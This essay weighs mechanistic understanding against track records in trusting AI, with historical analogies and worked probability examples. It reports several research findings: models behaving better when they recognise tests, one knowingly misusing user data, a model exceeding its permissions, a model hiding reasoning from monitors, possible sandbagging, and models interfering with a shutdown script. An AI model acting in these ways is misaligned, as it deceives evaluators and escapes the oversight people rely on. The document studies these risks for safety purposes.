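Anthropic concedes that its directions could mix awareness of tests with ethical behaviour, though it thinks their content makes this unlikely. The feature for fake or suspicious content gives some reason to doubt this, because it makes the word "fraud" more likely as well as "fake". Weakening it might therefore make the model worse at noticing fraud, whether or not it recognises a test. But in one transcript with this feature weakened, the model evidently did notice its own misconduct, since it wrote that it was breaking the rules on user data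 and used the data anyway. Anthropic also suggests that the changes may simply have made the model reason less well.

The researchers collected 1,000 runs in which nobody changed anything, all from an earlier version of the model, and looked at the ones that didn't mention a test. The activity of four awareness features predicted slightly better than chance which of those runs would go wrong. This suggests that awareness probably has some natural effect, though a weak one.

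The 8% figure describes an altered model in artificial situations, so it is not the real rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves. But the experiment does show that the score of zero depended partly on something that might be absent in ordinary use, and no one could have learned this from the score alone.

More realistic tests would also help. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model had improved even on tests it could not have distinguished from ordinary use, so awareness of being tested was probably not the main reason for its better results. But tests that realistic are getting harder to make. According to Anthropic, the later Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested much more often than earlier models, and tests can largely be distinguished from real use by the model's internal numbers. The company has so far found that this awareness has only modest effects on the model's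 behaviour.

### GPT-6 Astra's record at launch

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a very good record when it came out. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI adds to its products, did so 48% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI also said in its safety overview that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall.

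There were still reasons for caution. Transformer reported that Astra was much more likely than Sol to mention being tested, and that Apollo Research thought this made its tests of Astra less useful. OpenAI had also found that Astra could hide things from the programs that monitor its written reasoning, though mostly when researchers told it to try.

Astra also writes down less of its thinking than earlier models, so it may recognise tests more often than its text shows. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he worries that written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. He is concerned because nothing else can yet do the same job well.

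A test of whether a model oversteps its permissions would also miss a model that stayed within them but quietly did poor work. A low score wouldn't expose such a model, because the task might be hard. A tester could set the same task twice, with a different stated purpose each time, and compare the results. But a model that recognised the test might try equally hard both times.

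## Must understanding come first?

The priority claim is that people must understand a system's mechanism before they trust its capability. It can seem right for AI systems after enough cases in which a good record misled people.

Trusting a model can mean training it in a laboratory, releasing it to the public, or letting it make decisions that nobody can undo. Someone might sensibly demand understanding before a model controls a missile but not before a company trains it. Understanding can also mean different things, from naming a network's parts to the much harder task of predicting what it will do in a new situation.

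Understanding can also play different roles in a decision. It may be necessary, so that no other evidence could justify going ahead without it, or sufficient, so that no other evidence is needed, or it may be one kind of evidence to weigh with the rest. The priority claim, that understanding must come first, implies that it is necessary, but its role may differ from one act to another.

### Building a system

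Nobody can understand a network's mechanism before building the network, because training creates the mechanism. The claim that understanding must come before building therefore has to mean something weaker, such as that developers should understand their current models before they train more powerful ones.

Amodei shares the worry but doesn't call for a halt. In his 2025 essay, he called the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" and thought it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful systems work. He proposed faster interpretability research, which he expected to help gradually, since each advance lets people find more faults.

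He thought extremely powerful systems might arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems within 5 to 10 years. Even if it takes only five, the tools will arrive in 2030, three years after the later date. He hoped that limits on chip exports to China would give democracies a year or two to spare, which wouldn't close that gap. Meeting Anthropic's own goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027 would roughly close it.

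It is probably too strong to call the use of poorly understood systems unprecedented. Brewers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew it was alive. Nielsen's *Freeman Dyson on the role of failure in technology* quotes the physicist as saying that even after a century of building bicycles, it is very difficult to understand why they work. In 2011, engineers built a bicycle that balanced itself without either of the two effects that most explanations relied on. But a bicycle has one job, and its riders soon notice if it does that job badly. A poorly understood machine that people use for thousands of different jobs does seem to be new.

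Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that nobody should build AI much more capable than people with anything like today's methods. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the book's online supplement, they compare language models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's engineers could say exactly what every number in it meant. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that researchers understand language models less than a thousandth as well as Deep Blue's engineers understood their program, but admit that they didn't calculate the figure.

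The comparison is fair about the parts, but Deep Blue's engineers couldn't predict its moves; otherwise they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. They did know that it would only choose chess moves, and no one can read an AI agent's parameters and establish a comparable limit on its actions.

Yudkowsky and Soares are keen on interpretability and once urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on it, but they don't think it would be enough. MIRI's *The Problem* gives two reasons. The ability to plan around obstacles makes a system useful but would also help it get around people who tried to stop it, so researchers can't expect to find a separate part that causes the danger. And if developers reject models that show alarming thoughts, training may produce models with such thoughts in a form nobody can detect.

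Their case depends most on the idea of a first critical try. Developers normally improve AI by letting it fail and correcting it. MIRI expects that a system able to overpower humanity would leave nobody to correct it, so creating one would be irreversible. Critics such as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reply that people can learn a lot from weaker systems, whose failures they survive. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), his defenders answer that he never denied this, and that the question is whether people will learn enough.

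The two sides disagree about a quantity that nobody has a good way to measure. The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to each. VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI slowed its most advanced training afterwards to improve security, so people did learn from a failure they survived. But the agents had written down what they were doing, and a more careful system might not. Outside investigators also faced so much evidence that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

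For most models, understanding matters least at the building stage, because a model can do little harm while it stays in a secure laboratory. The July attack shows that the laboratory has to be secure, since those agents were working on a coding test and not for a customer. If a developer has good reason to think that a new model could escape a secure laboratory and that nobody could then stop it, training it is one of the irreversible decisions.

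### Steam engines and early flight

People who deny that understanding must come first often appeal to history. The computer scientist Lemire (2015) points out that engines came before thermodynamics, although courses teach them in the opposite order. He says that clean principles emerge only after the fact. ZME Science describes an experiment that supports him. Volunteers adjusted weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster, then passed their results to the next person. The wheels got faster, but the volunteers' understanding of why didn't improve.

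Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712, and people used such engines without a theory of heat until Sadi Carnot published the first real theory of them in 1824. But Newcomen knew a good deal. Experiments with air pumps in the 1600s had shown how hard the atmosphere presses. His engine filled a cylinder with steam and then sprayed in cold water, which condensed the steam and left a partial vacuum, so the atmosphere pushed the piston down. An engine builder could name every part, predict what a leaking valve would do, and make another engine from a description.

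The missing theory concerned efficiency. Carnot's reasoning, in its later form, shows that the largest share of heat an engine can turn into work is

1 − T₁/T₂

where T₂ is the temperature of the steam and T₁ that of the surroundings, both measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C and surroundings at 20°C, the limit is 1 − 293/373, or about 21%. The early engines managed about 0.5%. Not knowing this theory cost the owners a lot of coal, but it wasn't what made engines dangerous.

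Boilers were dangerous, especially after 1800, when engineers began to use steam at high pressure. One of Richard Trevithick's engines exploded at Greenwich in 1803 and killed several men. He responded with a second safety valve and a lead plug that melted if the boiler ran too hot. Explosions continued for a century, and in 1865 one on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than 1,100 people. These failures were obvious, and each one left wreckage to study while other boilers went on working. Many people died, but society could survive the failures and correct them.

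The Wright brothers had no good theory of lift when they flew in 1903. They learned by flying kites and gliders, often close to soft sand, rather than by crashing aeroplanes until one worked. After published figures disappointed them, they built a wind tunnel in 1901 and measured the lift of about 200 small wings, which gave them reliable figures for one part at a time. This partial understanding let them make their mistakes on models a few inches long instead of on full-size aeroplanes.

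So the history shows that people can build and use a machine without a complete theory, but not that they have done well with no understanding at all. It also comes mostly from machines whose failures were obvious. The example of refrigerators suggests that when failures are less obvious, knowledge of a mechanism can give a warning that decades of successful use do not. Manufacturers began to use chlorofluorocarbons as coolants around 1930 because they didn't burn or poison anyone, and the record stayed excellent for more than 40 years. In 1974 two chemists calculated that the gases would drift upwards and destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985.

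Some AI failures are obvious at once, as boiler explosions are, while others can stay hidden for years, as the ozone damage from CFC coolants did. A programmer finds out immediately if a coding assistant's program won't run. But a security hole in the program may go unnoticed for years, and by then thousands of companies may be using it.

### Two dams with the same record

Suppose two identical dams each have a computer system that opens and closes the floodgates. Both systems have worked for ten years without a mistake and have made exactly the same decisions. Engineers can read the rule the first system follows, but the second is a trained network that nobody understands.

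The difference hardly matters in an ordinary week. Similar weeks have occurred hundreds of times, and both systems handled all of them, so a manager would have no good reason to trust only the first.

The ten-year record probably doesn't show what would happen in a very large flood, because a once-in-a-century flood has about a 90% chance of not occurring in any given ten years (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). The engineers can look at the rule instead. The first system starts to open the gates when the water is a metre below the top of the dam, and the gates take two hours to open fully. In the past decade the water never rose faster than 20 centimetres an hour, so the gates had at least five hours to open. If it rises by a metre an hour, it will reach the top when the gates are only about half open.

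Understanding the first system has therefore made the engineers trust it less. The network might do better or worse in such a flood. But the engineers now know which conditions are dangerous, and they can fix the first system by changing one number. They could also work out whether the rule would suit a dam with slower gates, or what would happen if someone tampered with the water-level sensor.

They can still test the network on simulated floods, provided that they think of the right floods and simulate them realistically. They can also build a spillway, a channel that carries water away once it reaches a certain height. The spillway works whatever either system does, so it reduces the need to understand them.

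The systems differ only in what they would do under conditions that haven't occurred. This difference matters when those conditions are likely enough, or the harm bad enough, to affect the decision, and when neither a test nor a spillway can deal with them.

### Releasing a partly understood model

A company about to release a model usually has many test results and some knowledge of how the model works. Neel Nanda's position and a more sceptical one both suit this situation, but the claim that understanding must come first does not.

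In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) rejects his earlier view that looking inside models is the way to become highly confident about them. The argument for that view is that a deceptive model could fake good behaviour much more easily than it could fake its internal calculations. Nanda replies that this holds tests to a stricter standard than interpretability, which has deep problems of its own. The main one is that it is very hard to show that something is absent. Even if researchers understood 99% of a model, the deception could be in the other 1%.

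In the interview with Wiblin, he described how a partial explanation can mislead. Researchers had edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Asked for directions to the tower, the model gave trains to Rome, so the edit seemed to have replaced one stored fact with another. But later work found that after a mention of the Eiffel Tower, the model might also say that Barack Obama was born in Rome. The edit had apparently made "Rome" so strong that it overrode other answers, while the original fact about Paris was still there.

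He also described a case that his team investigated without looking inside the network. Some models had interfered with a script that would shut them down before they finished a set of maths problems, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation. Nanda's team read the models' written reasoning and found that they seemed confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, the interference stopped completely. Changing the instructions tested what caused the behaviour, so the team came to understand it, though not the units that produced it.

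Nanda concludes that developers should combine many imperfect methods. He would be very glad to have a tool that detected deception with medium reliability, as long as nobody treated its results as proof.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that a large model's parameters fill terabytes, and that no paragraph a person can grasp is likely to capture what they do. If one could, the model would hardly need to be so large. Any short description must also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They cite a study of DeepMind's Chinchilla in which researchers worked for months to find the parts responsible for one task, but those parts did worse when the format of the questions changed slightly.

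The objection about unusual cases is a good one, and it applies to any method that summarises a network. It matters less when people want to know one particular thing. The later analysis of Thompson's circuit showed that a sudden failure after weeks of good performance was very unlikely, even though it didn't explain the circuit's core timing mechanism. Similarly, someone who wants to know whether a model distinguishes tests from real use doesn't need a description of everything else the model does.

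Hendrycks and Hiscott also want to examine models, but they favour studying patterns of activity across many units, as meteorologists study pressure systems rather than single molecules. They have used such patterns to make models more honest. They object to explanations built up from small parts. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the search for deeper causal theories, and compares doing without them to structural engineers doing without models of wind. That seems right over decades, but a company releasing a model next month has to decide with the tools it has.

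Understanding, then, is one kind of evidence for deciding whether to release a model. A model that sorts emails can be released without it, but understanding alone is never enough, since people can misuse a system that its makers understand perfectly. The weight given to a particular piece of understanding should depend on how reliable it is.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a model has passed all its safety tests, but its developer thinks there is a 10% chance that it is faulty, meaning that it behaved well only because it recognised the tests. The developer also has a check that looks for signs of this fault in the model's internal numbers. The check catches 80% of faulty models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones.

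Out of 1,000 models like this one, about 100 are faulty, and the check misses 20 of them. The other 900 are sound, and 855 of those pass. So 20 of the 875 models that pass are faulty, and a clean result lowers the chance that the model is faulty from 10% to about 2.3%.

The check flags 80 faulty models and 45 sound ones, so a flagged model has a 64% chance of being faulty. The developer should investigate a flagged model, but the flag alone doesn't prove that the model is faulty.

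If the check catches fewer faulty models than the developer believes, a clean result means less.

| Share of faulty models caught | Faulty models that pass, out of 100 | Chance that a model with a clean result is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 2.3% |
| 50% | 50 | 5.5% |
| 30% | 70 | 7.6% |
| 5% | 95 | 10% |

In the bottom row, the check flags faulty and sound models equally often, so it provides no information. If a developer thinks the check is as likely to be useless in this way as to work as advertised, they should use the average catch rate, 42.5%. A clean result would then lower the chance that the model is faulty only to 6.3%.

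This could easily change the decision. If a faulty model would do 20 times as much harm as a sound one would do good, releasing the model is worthwhile only when the chance of a fault is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. A developer who trusts the check would release the model, but one with serious doubts about it would not.

How a developer uses the check also matters. Suppose the developer retrains every flagged model until it passes. If retraining fixes half of the 80 flagged faulty models and only hides the fault in the other half, all 1,000 models pass but 60 are still faulty, so a model that passes has a 6% chance of being faulty. If retraining only ever hides the fault, the chance is 10%, the same as before the check. This is MIRI's worry about driving bad thoughts out of sight, and it is a good reason to keep at least one check out of the training process.

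A second check helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. If the two have the same error rates and make independent mistakes, 4 of the 100 faulty models would pass both, along with about 812 sound ones, so the chance that a model passing both is faulty falls to 0.5%. If the second check misses the same 20 faulty models as the first, that chance stays above 2%. Nanda values interpretability partly because its mistakes may differ from those of ordinary tests.

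The hardest part is establishing the 80% catch rate. To measure a catch rate, researchers need models they know are faulty, so they build them. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team put a flaw into a model and other teams looked for it. Several found it, some with interpretability tools. But a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training, particularly if training has also rewarded the model for appearing harmless, so the real catch rate could be well below the measured one. VandeHei and Allen report that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its safety methods, wrote in September 2026 that these audits were getting really hard and would need new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability.

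### Irreversible decisions

Space probes are a good test of whether understanding is enough, because people design every part of them and can't repair them after launch. Yudkowsky describes two lost probes in his essay on irretrievability.

The Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to wear out. Its designers had expected it to need corrections, so they had made it able to receive new software by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect the battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna at Earth, and engineers could never again send the lander corrections or receive its signals.

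The $813 million Mars Observer stopped transmitting in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators think that fuel vapour had leaked past a valve during 11 months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers knew the relevant chemistry and physics and had tested the probe on Earth, but they hadn't foreseen the combination of a slow leak, weightlessness and a long flight.

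Knowing the mechanism wasn't enough, and such knowledge doesn't help if it never reaches the people in charge. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay writes that at least two people had calculated how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode, roughly as one did in 1986. Their reports were secret, and the control room didn't display the figure that would have warned the operators.

Whether understanding is necessary is a harder question, and the priority claim is most plausible here. When failures can be corrected, the first few become part of the record and improve it, but when they can't, the record can contain only successes and rehearsals. If a failure would do a thousand times as much harm as a success would do good, the chance of failure has to be below about 0.1%, and even the two independent checks in the example left a 0.5% chance.

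Understanding a system can let people predict what it will do in conditions that no test has covered, as it did with the dam and the ozone layer. But there are other ways to make such a decision acceptable. Sometimes people can make it reversible, as when a bank holds a large payment for a day or a company keeps a copy of its files where an agent can't delete them. In other cases, a separate safeguard can limit the damage, as a spillway does. It is reasonable to require that somebody either understands the system well enough to say what it would do in the conditions that matter, or has a safeguard that works whatever the system does. Without either, a clean record doesn't justify handing over the decision.

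Even partial understanding must be in a form people can use. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) assumes that nobody will ever fully understand AI agents in computer security, and sets six conditions for relying on them anyway. One example is an agent that can change a company's firewall, which controls what traffic enters its network.

1. Someone states what the understanding covers and what it assumes, for example that the agent handles only office computers.
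2. People can inspect the evidence itself, such as the logs behind each change, and don't have to accept the agent's summary.
3. A named person is responsible for each decision to rely on it.
4. The company keeps a list of what it doesn't know.
5. The knowledge is enough for somebody to step in and reverse a change.
6. Someone reviews all of this when the agent or the network changes.

These conditions are sensible, though a company could meet all six and still be badly wrong about the agent. They mainly ensure that somebody is looking for the mistake and can act on it. An irreversible decision can't satisfy the fifth condition.

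Dykstra has a useful reply to people who say we delegate to colleagues without examining their brains. Colleagues often say when they are unsure, and others learn to notice their doubt, but AI systems tend to sound equally fluent whether they are right or wrong. Hidden instructions in a document may also be enough to redirect an AI agent, whereas an outsider who wants to mislead a colleague has to deceive a person.

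### When no explanation is available

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) argue in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* that explanation can fail even when an honest, well-informed system does its best to explain itself to a willing listener. They define an explanation as reasons for accepting a claim, which the explainer gives by linking the claim to something the listener already knows. This is difficult because the explainer has to find out what the listener knows.

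In their simplest model, the explainer knows N concepts and tries them one at a time, and the listener shares K of them. The average number of tries before one works is

N / (K + 1)

With 1,000 concepts of which 9 are shared, it takes 100 tries on average. With 99 shared, it takes 10.

Neither side knows how many concepts they share, so each failed try is a reason to think there are few. If every possible number of shared concepts seemed equally likely at first, the chance that the next try works is 1 in 2 before any failures, 1 in 3 after one and 1 in 11 after nine. If the explanation is worth the effort of ten tries, it is reasonable to stop after nine failures. But if 9 of 1,000 concepts are shared, about 92% of such conversations would end before reaching any of them, even though the explanation existed and both sides wanted it.

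The result is narrower than the title suggests. It concerns one conversation with a limited budget, such as a doctor's appointment, whereas researchers can study a widely used model for years. It also concerns reasons that satisfy a listener. The engineers who read the dam's rule needed to know what the system would do, and plausible reasons for its past decisions wouldn't have told them.

The failure of an explanation also doesn't oblige people to trust a system. They need to trust it only if they have already decided to use its output, and they can often choose not to. As Amodei noted, companies have kept models out of some uses because they couldn't explain the output. Truong and colleagues themselves call trust an inferior substitute for explanation, and warn that a language model might win trust with fluent but false explanations.

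Declining to use a system has drawbacks, as London argued about opaque medical programs, and it isn't always possible. A loan applicant can't choose how the bank assesses the application. A company that holds back may lose business to one that doesn't, and then the risky system goes into use anyway.

But the loss from delay is often small where the danger is greatest. If the owners of the second dam keep an engineer in charge of the floodgates while they test the network on simulated floods, the delay costs them little more than the engineer's salary.
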